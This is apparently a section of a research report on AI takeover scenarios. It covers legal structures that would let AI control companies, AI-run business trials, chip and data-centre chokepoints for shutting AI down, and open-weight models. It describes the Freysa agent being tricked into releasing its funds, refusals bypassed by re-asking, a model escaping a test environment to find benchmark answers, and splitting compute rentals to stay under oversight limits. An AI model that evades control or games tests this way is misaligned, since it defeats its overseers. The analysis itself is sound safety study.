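| Gradual disempowerment | Advising and operating | People and their institutions |

Only the Flash Economy needs AI to own things, or at least to control something that owns them on its behalf. The other stories don't, because human owners can keep their legal rights and still be unable to use them. Shareholders can dismiss a manager, but they need to know that something is wrong and have someone else who can do the job. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued in 1932 that the scattered shareholders of large American corporations had little control over their managers. Those shareholders could at least hire another human manager, but if only AI could run the factories,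 the replacement might have the same faults as the system it replaced.

Ownership still matters early on. An AI system with legal title to a factory could ask the courts and police to protect it from people. Without title, it has to rely on its owners not noticing, not caring or not being able to afford a change.

### What the law allows

AI systems are not legal persons, so they can't own property, be party to a contract or sue in their own names. Corporate directors usually have to be human. Arbel and colleagues cite Delaware's version of this rule, which is especially important because more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated there.

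The law generally holds people and firms to promises that software makes on their behalf. *Principals* (D'Souza, 2026) describes a man who asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares in 2022 and was wrongly told that he could claim the discount after his trip. The airline refused to pay, arguing that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had said. A Canadian tribunal called this argument "remarkable" and made the airline pay. Rulings like this give firms a reason to supervise their AI, but a weak one if the mistakes cost less than the supervision.

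A company, however, *is* a legal person. An AI system may not need legal rights if it can direct a company that has them.

### A company without members

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American law already allows this. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), a business whose owners, called members, are not normally responsible for its debts. The members write an operating agreement that sets out how the company makes decisions. A person could form an LLC, write an agreement under which a program determines the company's actions, and then withdraw. The company would have no members, but the agreement would still require it to follow the program.

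The key step in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2015) is that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to the state of any algorithm. Two people can agree to divide money according to a coin toss, even though the coin isn't a legal person. Similarly, an operating agreement could require a company to buy whichever house a program selects. *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern, 2019) explains that the program would then have legal personhood or something very close to it, because it could own property, make contracts and go to court through the company.

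The lawyer Matthew Scherer rejected the memberless company after examining state LLC laws and court decisions on legal personhood. But he accepted that another of Bayern's methods would let an AI system effectively control a company. The founder sets up two LLCs, A and B, with identical agreements that put the AI system in charge, then makes each a member of the other and withdraws from both. Each company now has a member, so rules about companies without members don't apply, but no human owns either one.

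LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts that Bayern's method works but argues that it makes AI more dangerous. Companies without human controllers would do best in crime, because there would be nobody to imprison. American governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, so they might not notice if a program controlled one.

Bayern thinks such companies would be very hard to prevent. In an interview with Cambridge University Press (2021), he pointed out that there are many jurisdictions to choose from and many ways to get the same result. He and his colleagues have also studied similar structures in German and Swiss law. He may be too confident about how courts would react. A judge faced with a harmful company that nobody owned could look for a reason to dissolve it or to hold its founder responsible. But the judge would be acting after the harm, and might not be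 able to recover money that the program had already moved abroad.

Bayern's method would give a DAO in the Flash Economy most of the legal powers it needs to buy property companies and give away houses. The Production Web doesn't require such an unusual method, because its boards hand over control themselves.

### Laws against AI personhood

By the end of June 2026, legislatures in at least nine American states had considered or passed laws to prevent AI from becoming a legal person, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

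| State | Status by the end of June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Law since 2024 |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026 |
| Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington, Missouri | Bills pending |

The Idaho and Utah laws stop government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill argued that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. These measures rule out direct ownership by AI systems, but they don't obviously affect Bayern's method, in which the legal person is an ordinary company.

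Ohio's bill would also prohibit AI systems from owning property or holding a leadership position in a business, according to the official summary, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025). The bill was still in committee in June, and it will lapse if the legislature doesn't pass it by the end of 2026. Even this bill might do little to stop the Production Web, because a company could appoint a human chief executive who approved every recommendation the software made. An outsider would find it hard to tell this apart from real leadership.

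### Delaware's AI companies

Delaware may do the opposite, as its draft bill would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), with an AI agent as its legally recognised manager. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* explains that an AIC could own property, sue and take on debts in its own name. Each would have a single member, a person or an organisation, who must keep it supplied with enough capital. AICs could operate only inside a trial overseen by a committee including the state's attorney general and chief justice.

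The member would not be liable for the company's debts unless they gave it too little capital or used it for fraud or other lawbreaking. This is the most disputed part of the plan. WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* reports that David Hoffman, a law professor, worried about "outsourcing liability". Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, replied that the aim is to define where liability falls, not to shield anyone from it. She announced the proposal with John Nay, whose company builds legal rules into AI systems. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that a legal identity gives courts a definite target for damages. It does, but this helps a victim only if the company has enough money to pay.

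The rule that each AIC must have a member ensures human ownership only if that member has to be a human. If one AIC could be the member of another, the result might resemble Bayern's pair of companies.

AICs are not yet legal. Delaware's proposal was still a draft on November 19, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). WHYY expected lawmakers to consider it in January, and it needs the support of three-fifths of the members of each house. In October, the chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

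Delaware's reasons resemble version 1c of the Production Web, where countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a centre for corporate governance at the University of Delaware, told WHYY that a state with so many companies would be irresponsible to ignore the idea. In April, the billionaire Mark Cuban wrote that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a digital currency. Spotlight Delaware reports that the governor replied, "On it!" Since American states generally recognise companies formed in other states, Ohio might have trouble keeping out a Delaware company with an AI manager. But so far Delaware is proposing a small trial, with more supervision than an ordinary company gets.

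### The algorithmic corporation

In Arbel and colleagues' plan, each algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, would have a secure digital certificate, and the law would recognise an action as the company's only if it carried that certificate. The human owner would give the master key to an AI manager, which could issue limited permissions to other systems. For example, one copy of Claude might be able to inspect a network but not change it, while another could spend up to $100. A bank would need to check only whether the permission covered the payment, not which copy had made the request or whether two requests came from the same copy.

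Investigators could trace every action back through these permissions to the company and its owner. Owners would have to disclose their names, which many states don't require of LLC owners. An A-corp also couldn't escape blame by arguing that one of its agents had exceeded its authority. Arbel and colleagues think few people would adopt this voluntarily, so they want the law to require AI agents to show credentials for important transactions and to require businesses to check those credentials.

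One objection is that A-corps would hasten gradual disempowerment, because successful ones would accumulate much of the economy's wealth. Arbel and colleagues reply that AI will probably do a growing share of the work anyway, and that without A-corps the profits might go to the few companies that develop it. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who lose their jobs, or to everyone. Taxing A-corps might do less damage than taxing people, who may work less when they keep less of their pay. Voters could also ban AI from critical sectors, tie a company's permitted size to its record, or require developers to train their systems in more varied ways.

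The first part of this reply is convincing. Most of the stories don't need AI to have special legal status, so refusing to create A-corps wouldn't prevent them. The second part holds only if voters keep their power after the economy stops depending on their work, which *Gradual Disempowerment* doubts.

A-corps might also speed up competitive erosion, which the reply doesn't address. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so in most cases an owner could lose no more than their stake. This would reduce the financial risk of leaving an AI manager unsupervised, and the boards in Critch's story give up their check-ins because supervision costs too much. Owners could still take out an A-corp's money as dividends and close it, which is a strong safeguard as long as they are willing to use it. But Arbel and colleagues suggest that some owners might prefer to pay their AI managers a kind of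 salary to spend on the managers' own goals.

### How well does AI run a business?

The best-known early test was Anthropic's *Project Vend*, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money, and employees persuaded Claude to sell them tungsten cubes for almost nothing. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes Claude's behavior at one point as an identity crisis.

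In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave them better tools and added shops in New York and London. Anthropic reported that weeks with a loss became rare. People could still manipulate the system, and it still made legal mistakes. Andon Labs, which worked on the project, put a similar machine in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*. Journalists there talked it into giving away its snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to *Il Sole 24 Ore*.

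Models have done better in simulations. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with almost $5,500. A simulation can include dishonest suppliers, but it can't easily reproduce a roomful of journalists who have time to experiment with the model.

Andon Market is a harder test. Luna, its AI manager, started with a three-year lease and a budget of $100,000. Early revenue was $2,000, according to the Retail Owners Institute, and the shop was still losing money in September. One of its founders thought that Luna could do each task but might lack some strategic ability. Luna also had trouble with memory. In August, it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of an attendance policy it had written itself (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager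 just fired its first human worker*).

A café in Stockholm seems to have had a better start, although some early customers may have come out of curiosity. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes its first two weeks. Andon Labs signed the lease there as well.

The newest results come from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on December 5, 2026. Three leading models each started five online businesses from their own ideas, with $1,000 per business and no human help. They had 77 hours to make a profit, but all fifteen businesses lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) lists the rules, which included easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours and no unsolicited messages to potential customers.

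| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $311 |

Astra came first without selling anything, mainly because it spent little. A program that did nothing would have beaten all three models. Claude's businesses found nearly all the customers, including four for a service called Santa Picked Up, but spent more to get them.

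These results show that current models can set up a business without help, but not whether they can run one profitably. Seventy-seven hours is too short to tell, since many human businesses also lose money in their first week. If the average loss of $183 continued at the same rate, the starting money would last about two and a half weeks.

### Who holds the money?

Each business in this test had an American bank account and a debit card, so the models could spend real money without asking anyone. Ordinary firms can now buy similar services. In November, a company called Aion launched an agent that pays a firm's bills and chases its unpaid invoices, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Aion Launches AI Agent for Business Finance, Banking, Payments, Cards & Credit* (2026). But an AI system can't be a bank's legal customer, so a person or company has to hold the account, and can normally ask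 the bank to close it or cancel the card.

Digital currency is different because anyone who knows a wallet's secret key can spend what is in it, whether or not the law recognises them. In 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account. News reports described the bot as rich after people sent it other digital currencies. But its creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled the wallet, much as a trustee would, so the bot was not really an independent owner.

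An agent called Freysa had more control. Its developers set up a game in which it guarded a pot of digital currency, and they told it never to give the money away. Players paid for each message they sent it. On the 482nd attempt, a player convinced Freysa that its function for sending money was actually for receiving it, and the agent released the whole pot, about $47,000. Software could therefore control money in 2024, but a DAO as easy to fool as Freysa would go bankrupt before it could buy any houses.

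Even an agent with the only copy of a key needs a computer to run on. Whoever operates that computer can switch the agent off, although the money might then be lost to everyone.

### How close is the Production Web?

AI already advises many firms and operates a few small ones. It can control money if someone gives it a digital key or a bank card, but it legally owns nothing. Today's firms are therefore somewhere near the start of Critch's story, before automated companies outcompete the rest and begin to trade mainly with one another.

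The legal barriers are the least important for this story. A board can follow an AI system's advice on everything without breaking the rule that directors must be human. The law is a bigger obstacle to the Flash Economy, at least until its DAOs have drones. Bayern's method or a loosely written Delaware law could remove much of that obstacle.

The technical barriers are more serious, though they may not last. Models lose track of their own policies and act on false claims from people trying to cheat them. A large company run by such a model would attract thousands of fraudsters. But Project Vend went from losses to mostly profitable weeks within a year, and some of the improvement came from better tools and procedures, which any firm could copy.

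The commercial barrier is that the businesses in these tests have no advantage over human ones. Critch's automated companies win because they close deals faster, and speed is little use to a shop with hardly any customers. However, the Production Web begins when established companies, which already have customers and suppliers, replace their managers one by one, so start-ups may be the wrong firms to study. A model that can't find buyers for a new website might still be good at scheduling a factory's production. An agent that takes over a firm's accounts department could therefore be a more important step towards the Production Web than a shop with no human manager.

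Owners can also still close a firm that an AI system runs. Andon Labs could close Andon Market and lose little more than the remaining rent. By the end of Critch's story, the automated companies supply people's basic needs, so their owners could no longer close them without risking their own lives.

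## Could the few owners of chips and data centres stop the process?

Even if a firm's owners can't or won't close it, the AI that runs it needs chips, and whoever controls the chips could switch it off. The multipolar stories mostly assume that nobody can do this by the time it matters. But few companies make AI chips and few own large numbers of them, so there are several chokepoints where a small group could in theory stop everyone else.

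### From lithography to the cloud

Lithography machines use light to print the circuits of AI chips on silicon. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that print with it. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, produces most of the world's advanced chips. Samsung and Intel are its only serious rivals outside China. AI chips also need very fast memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

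Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips, but Google and Amazon design their own, and AMD and Huawei also compete. The chips go into data centres, whose owners use them or rent them out.

| Stage | Serious suppliers | State of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography for the finest circuits | 1 | ASML has no competitor |
| Making advanced chips | 3 outside China | TSMC makes most of them |
| Fast memory | 3 | They make nearly all of it |
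| Designing AI chips | 5 | Nvidia leads |
| Owning AI chips | 5 very large owners, many small ones | Google owns about 25% |
| Developing the best models | 4 to 8, depending on the definition | Leads often last only months |

Counting suppliers at one stage can be misleading. TSMC makes the main AI chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, so a developer that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's still depends on the same factories. Those factories depend on ASML.

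The companies at the top of the supply chain can stop the growth of computing power, but not systems that are already running. According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at the same rate, a one-year halt in production would leave the world with 40% of the compute it would otherwise have had, but every existing chip would still work. A halt at TSMC would also cut off chips for phones, cars and medical equipment, so governments would be very reluctant to order one.

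### Who owns the chips, and who rents them?

To stop AI systems that are already running, people would need the cooperation of whoever houses them. Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers, companies with very large fleets of data centres, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned about 25% of the total, Microsoft about 17%, Amazon 13%, Meta 11% and Oracle 5%. If the remaining 29% belonged to a great many small owners, the effective number of owners, weighted by size, would be about 8. The shares are approximate, partly because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its figures for China.

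OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. At the end of 2025, one Amazon campus in Indiana held hardware for Anthropic equivalent to about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total at a million or more, so that campus may have provided nearly half of it.

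Anthropic also rents from a rival. In May 2026, it took the entire capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that belongs to SpaceX, the owner of xAI. The site has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic needed the chips because it had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage were growing at a rate of 80-fold a year. The deal, which includes part of the newer Colossus 2, could cost up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025.

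Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, reserved the right to take the compute back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". This is almost exactly the power that the multipolar stories assume nobody has. But Willison pointed out in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026) that Musk himself would presumably decide what counts as harm, and called the clause a new supply risk for Anthropic. Using it would also lose Musk a lot of money, because by October Anthropic was his AI business's biggest customer (Parekh, *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI*, 2026).

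### What can a host see and do?

A host knows who pays the bill and how much computing they use. It can often tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, because training keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while use by the public rises and falls through the day. It can limit a customer's capacity, refuse to renew a contract or cut the power, all of which are much easier than getting back a chip that someone has bought and installed. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* argues that digital controls make it possible to apply new restrictions quickly.

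It is much harder for a host to judge what the computing is for. Amazon, for example, has a contract with Anthropic, which serves many other companies. One company's agent might be scheduling deliveries while another's is planning a fraud, and Amazon would have to read the text the model is processing to tell them apart. Customers pay Amazon to keep that text private, and encryption may prevent Amazon from reading it. Anthropic can see more, but it can't reliably detect hidden goals either.

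A host can therefore cut off a whole developer much more easily than one misbehaving agent, but doing so would cut off all the developer's users, from hospitals to fraudsters. A developer can withdraw individual models, as Anthropic did in June when the government restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But sometimes the developer can't do this alone. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI has no operational control over the chips involved. Those chips might add about 25% to OpenAI's total compute.

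### The rule on remote access

In November 2026, the US government tried to control AI compute through the companies that host it. It had long barred Chinese companies from buying the best American AI chips, but those companies could still rent the chips in other countries. In 2009, the Commerce Department had concluded that renting out computing power was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

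The new rule took effect on November 19. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will use them to supply a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score is about 15,800, and the limit is equal to about 760 H100s. OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, more than 2,000 times the limit.

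Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), US-based companies are exempt from this requirement if monthly reports are filed, and countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

Within about two weeks, this led companies to delay or cancel $12.58 billion of AI cloud business tracked by the research firm SemiAnalysis, according to a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nvidia reportedly told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four countries in Southeast Asia, and banks paused related loans. If these reports are right, one government can influence data centres on the other side of the world without owning or inspecting them, because the owners want more American chips.

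It has less power over chips that are already in place. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) quoted earlier guidance that let genuine data centre operators keep using such chips until further notice. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that, under the new rule, data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence or they will "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for a host that wants to expand, but much less so for one that already has all the chips it needs.

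The rule also requires someone to judge what computing is for, which is difficult. It exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. Many of these are now large transformers, the same kind of network that language models use, so the two can look similar from outside. A customer with a real shopping business could have a strong incentive to label its other work as recommendations. Even without such mislabelling, restricted chips have got past controls. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, not far short of OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

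The Commerce Department agency that issued the rule says it is meant to prevent foreign data centres from getting around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). The government was therefore limiting a rival's access, which is politically much easier than switching off systems that its own companies and voters use. The rule may also weaken the chokepoint in the long run, because it gives Chinese companies another reason to develop their own chips.

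### What happens when a host fails?

Accidental outages give some idea of what a deliberate shutdown would be like. On November 12, 2026, much of Microsoft's email and office software stopped working, and users in 74 countries and territories reported problems within about an hour (Spiker, *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*, 2026). The outage lasted more than 24 hours and affected police departments, schools, governments, OpenAI and Anthropic (Haranas, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, 2026). Haranas also cites an estimate that a serious outage costs a business $1.85 million an hour on average. At that rate, a full day would cost a business about $44 million.

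The cause resembles the start of Christiano's automation cascade. In July, Microsoft had begun installing a software change with a hidden defect, which caused no trouble for more than three months. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) explains that the defect caused a failure only when three things happened together: maintenance had reduced the number of available servers, Microsoft had moved traffic from its Teams messaging and meeting software onto the same machines, and North American users were at their busiest. Without the defect, the servers could have coped with all three. As servers stopped responding, the system automatically sent their traffic elsewhere, and at the worst point more than 80% of the servers in a key gateway had failed. Microsoft's tests had missed the defect because its laboratories used different equipment and a different mix of traffic.

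However, engineers could find the fault, and nothing tried to stop them from fixing it. In Christiano's story, influence-seeking systems would try to stop them. The outage therefore makes the first half of his story more believable but has little bearing on the second.

Developers who look independent can also fail together because they share a host. On September 3, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down at about the same time. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called this unusual. SpaceX's AI business confirmed a failure at its Memphis site and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, so its rented chips in Memphis may have been involved. OpenAI blamed a routing error. *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026) found no public confirmation of a common cause, and at least part of the overlap could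 be a coincidence.

Hosts have become better at surviving the loss of a single site, which makes an AI system harder to shut down. In March, during the war between Iran, the United States and Israel, drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and customers moved their work to Amazon's other sites. This helps protect a hospital's records, but an AI system that someone was trying to stop could move in the same way unless the host blocked its account everywhere.

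Cutting the power also works, but it disrupts services that people rely on. In October, a fault in an underground cable cut power to one of the three groups of data centres that Google runs in its London region. Banks, courts and hospitals had trouble for about six hours. Google attributed part of the failure to badly configured control software that should have checked the position of a physical circuit breaker. People can still open a breaker by hand, but a data centre's electricity supply already depends partly on software.

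### Would the hosts use their power?

Google, Microsoft and Amazon own about 55% of the world's AI compute, so three companies could switch off more than half of it. All five hyperscalers are American, so one government could order them to act together. No other group in the multipolar stories is as small or as easy to find. Most of the thousands of firms in the Production Web would probably rent their computing from one of the five.

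Without such an order, a host has little reason to act. Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of about $18 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If Amazon turned away a large developer, Google or Microsoft could host it instead. The hosts could all agree to refuse a developer, but each would be tempted to break the agreement, which could also raise the same antitrust problems as a joint pause by developers.

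A shortage of chips changes this somewhat. Rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. When capacity is that scarce, refusing a developer costs the host less because the host can quickly find a new tenant, and it hurts the developer more because the developer can't easily find another host. But the new tenant would probably be another AI developer, so the refusal might change who runs AI without reducing how much of it there is.

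Even if all five hyperscalers shut down every AI chip they own, the rest of the world would still have 29% of the compute. At the end of 2025, that share equalled about 5.8 million H100s, more than three times what OpenAI was using. If the total stock kept tripling every year and chipmakers sold all their new chips to the remaining owners, those owners would replace the lost 71% in about six months. Finding enough power and buildings could take longer. A lasting shutdown would therefore need the chipmakers to take part too, and it could last for years if ASML, TSMC or Nvidia joined.

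The same concentration could let the hosts take power themselves. Google is a host, a part-owner of Anthropic and, through Google DeepMind, a direct competitor. About half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and runs Google's own models for business customers. If Google kept all of this compute for itself, it would gain the equivalent of up to 2.5 million H100s, and some of its rivals would lose their supply the same day. A host could use a clause like Musk's, which lets it decide what harms humanity, to justify such a step whether or not the danger was real. Private companies' power to cut off compute makes a multipolar catastrophe less likely, but it also makes it easier for one company to end up in charge of everything.

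Hosts could also lose the ability to shut AI systems down. They have the same reasons as other firms to automate their engineering, security and customer checks. If AI agents did most of this work, an order to shut down other AI systems would have to go through them. The head of a cloud company might then give the order and find that nothing happened, like the military leaders in Christiano's story. The simplest safeguard is to keep some people who know how to cut the power by hand and have undisputed access to the building. This costs little compared with a data centre, but it helps only if someone decides to cut the power.

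### How much would this weaken each story?

The chokepoint weakens the Production Web story most. The automated companies spread over several years, in view of governments, and their software would probably run in ordinary data centres. Governments could order the operators to stop running it while the companies still employed people who knew how to work without it. That opportunity would end when those people retired, which in Critch's story happens only a few years after automated engineering spreads. Countries competing for automated companies would have a reason not to give the order, as in version 1c. But the United States could force many of them to cooperate by threatening to withhold chips, at least until they had another supplier.

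The Flash Economy leaves much less time, because within five months its DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company, presumably including the hosts. A DAO might also be small enough to escape notice. The American rule applies to each data centre, or group of linked data centres, so a customer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected hosts without any of them reaching the limit. Strict identity checks would make this harder, but people would still have to act within a few months, while the DAOs were making everyone richer and hardly anyone wanted them to stop.

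In the automation cascade, concentrated ownership of chips and data centres makes the breakdown more likely, because unrelated AI systems can fail together if they share a host. It could also make the takeover less likely, because people who still controlled the data centres could cut the power to systems that refused to obey. But people in the story can't recover from losing these systems, so cutting the power would complete the breakdown as well as stop the takeover. Cutting the power is much more useful in the early incidents, when people can still do without the systems that misbehave.

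The captured-sensors story already accounts for data centres, because the machines seize them at the end. Until then, every report is favourable, so nobody has a reason to shut anything down. Control over the data centres still helps a little, because the machines must take a visible physical step that guards might resist. Armed forces would probably run their most important systems on their own hardware, outside the control of any commercial host.

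Concentrated ownership of chips and data centres makes little difference in the measured-goals story or gradual disempowerment. In both, people lose control through many decisions that each seem reasonable, so there is no obvious moment to cut the power. In gradual disempowerment, the data-centre owners might even make things worse if governments came to depend on them rather than on workers for revenue.

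How long people could use the chokepoint depends on which part of the chain they control. Hosting could become less concentrated fairly soon, since Anthropic has planned to buy a large number of Google's chips instead of only renting them, OpenAI is interested in owning compute, and people can run open-weight models on private hardware. The leading developers' growing share of compute could also make them less dependent on today's hosts. Control over chipmaking should last longer, because companies have spent decades trying to match TSMC and nobody sells a substitute for ASML's best machines. Even automated companies that had escaped their hosts would need these suppliers to replace worn-out chips until they could build chip factories themselves, which is roughly what the manufacturers in Critch's stories learn to do.

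## Do open-weight models create many AI owners whom nobody can control?

A hosting company can't cut off a model that someone runs on private hardware, and the developer can't withdraw it after publishing the weights.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, says that developers who release a model's weights can no longer monitor how people use it, control who has access, improve the safeguards on existing copies or take the model back. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect after release, but anyone with the weights can often reverse it. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused the institute's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

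Users also benefit from developers' loss of control over open-weight models. A hospital can keep its patients' data on its own machines, and no supplier can change or discontinue the model it relies on.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3 in July, so it can't suspend the model the way Anthropic suspended two of its own in June. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 drew scrutiny in August because it had escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot could correct the next version, but not the copies that people had already downloaded.

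Developers can also try to remove dangerous skills before release. Moonshot left material about cyberattacks out of the training of K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. Leaving it out doubled the failure rate, but the released model still solved far more tasks than K3, which solved 33.3%. Someone with suitable data and enough compute could probably also teach the released model the missing skills.

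### From one file to a thousand copies

Having a model's file is very different from being able to run it, and running one copy is very different from running thousands. K3 and K3.1 Pro each have 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the file should take up

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

The actual file is 1.56 terabytes, according to the cloud company Spheron, presumably because some parts use more than 4 bits. It fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

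Anyone who runs the model has to load all of this into the memory of AI chips. Eight of Nvidia's B300 chips have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, which leaves some room for the conversations. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide to running the model with free software, calls eight B300s a tight fit and lists a minimum of 16 of the older B200 chips. Nvidia's *Kimi-K3* uses 32 of the still older H200 chips.

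Hyperstack, which rents out chips, ran a copy of K3 for $64 an hour. This was a spot price, a discount for capacity that the company can take back at short notice. A full year at that price would cost

$64 × 24 × 365 ≈ $560,000

| What someone has | What it requires | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| The file | 1.56 terabytes of storage | The price of a hard drive |
| One working copy | 8 B300 chips or 16 B200s | $64 an hour, or $560,000 a year |
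| A thousand working copies | 8,000 B300s or 16,000 B200s | $64,000 an hour, or $560 million a year |

A thousand agents would cost less than this, because one loaded copy of the weights can run several instances at once. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* compares three speeds. A copy running on B300 chips handles about 7 conversations at a time at the slowest speed and about 1 at the fastest. At 7 per copy, a thousand agents would need about 143 copies and cost about $80 million a year. Nvidia's larger rack-sized system handles about 171 conversations at the slowest speed, so six of these systems might be enough for a thousand agents.

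A small company or a criminal gang could therefore afford a few agents as capable as K3, but only a large firm, a state or a very successful DAO could afford a thousand. A thousand copies would also be hard to hide. Even if each of their 8,000 chips counted as only one H100, the total would be more than ten times the limit in the American rule on remote access, while a single copy is far below it.

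Smaller models are much cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer chips match the best AI systems from a year or less before. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best model that fits on a single server is 10 points below the leader on a widely used index, and the best that fits on a single chip is 23 points below. According to The AI Wire, 83% of all downloads are of far weaker models, with fewer than a billion parameters, which could not run a company.

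### Who runs the large open models?

Most people who use a large open-weight model probably rent it from a host. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) a day. That is twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March.

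A host can cut off these customers, but they can take the same model to another host the next day. The only owners nobody can cut off are those who have both the weights and the chips to run them. For the largest models, there are far fewer of these owners than downloads.

Open models have a large share of some markets. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models by tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many different models, had open weights. Chinese developers had built seven of the eight. This ranking probably overstates open models' share of all AI use, because many customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. In a Mozilla survey of software developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach a finished product, and the most common complaint was the cost of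 computing.

### Many owners, few base models

Fortune reported in August that Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's in 2026. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) shows that Chinese models as a group overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* puts China's share of downloads of popular new models at 44% and America's at 28%.

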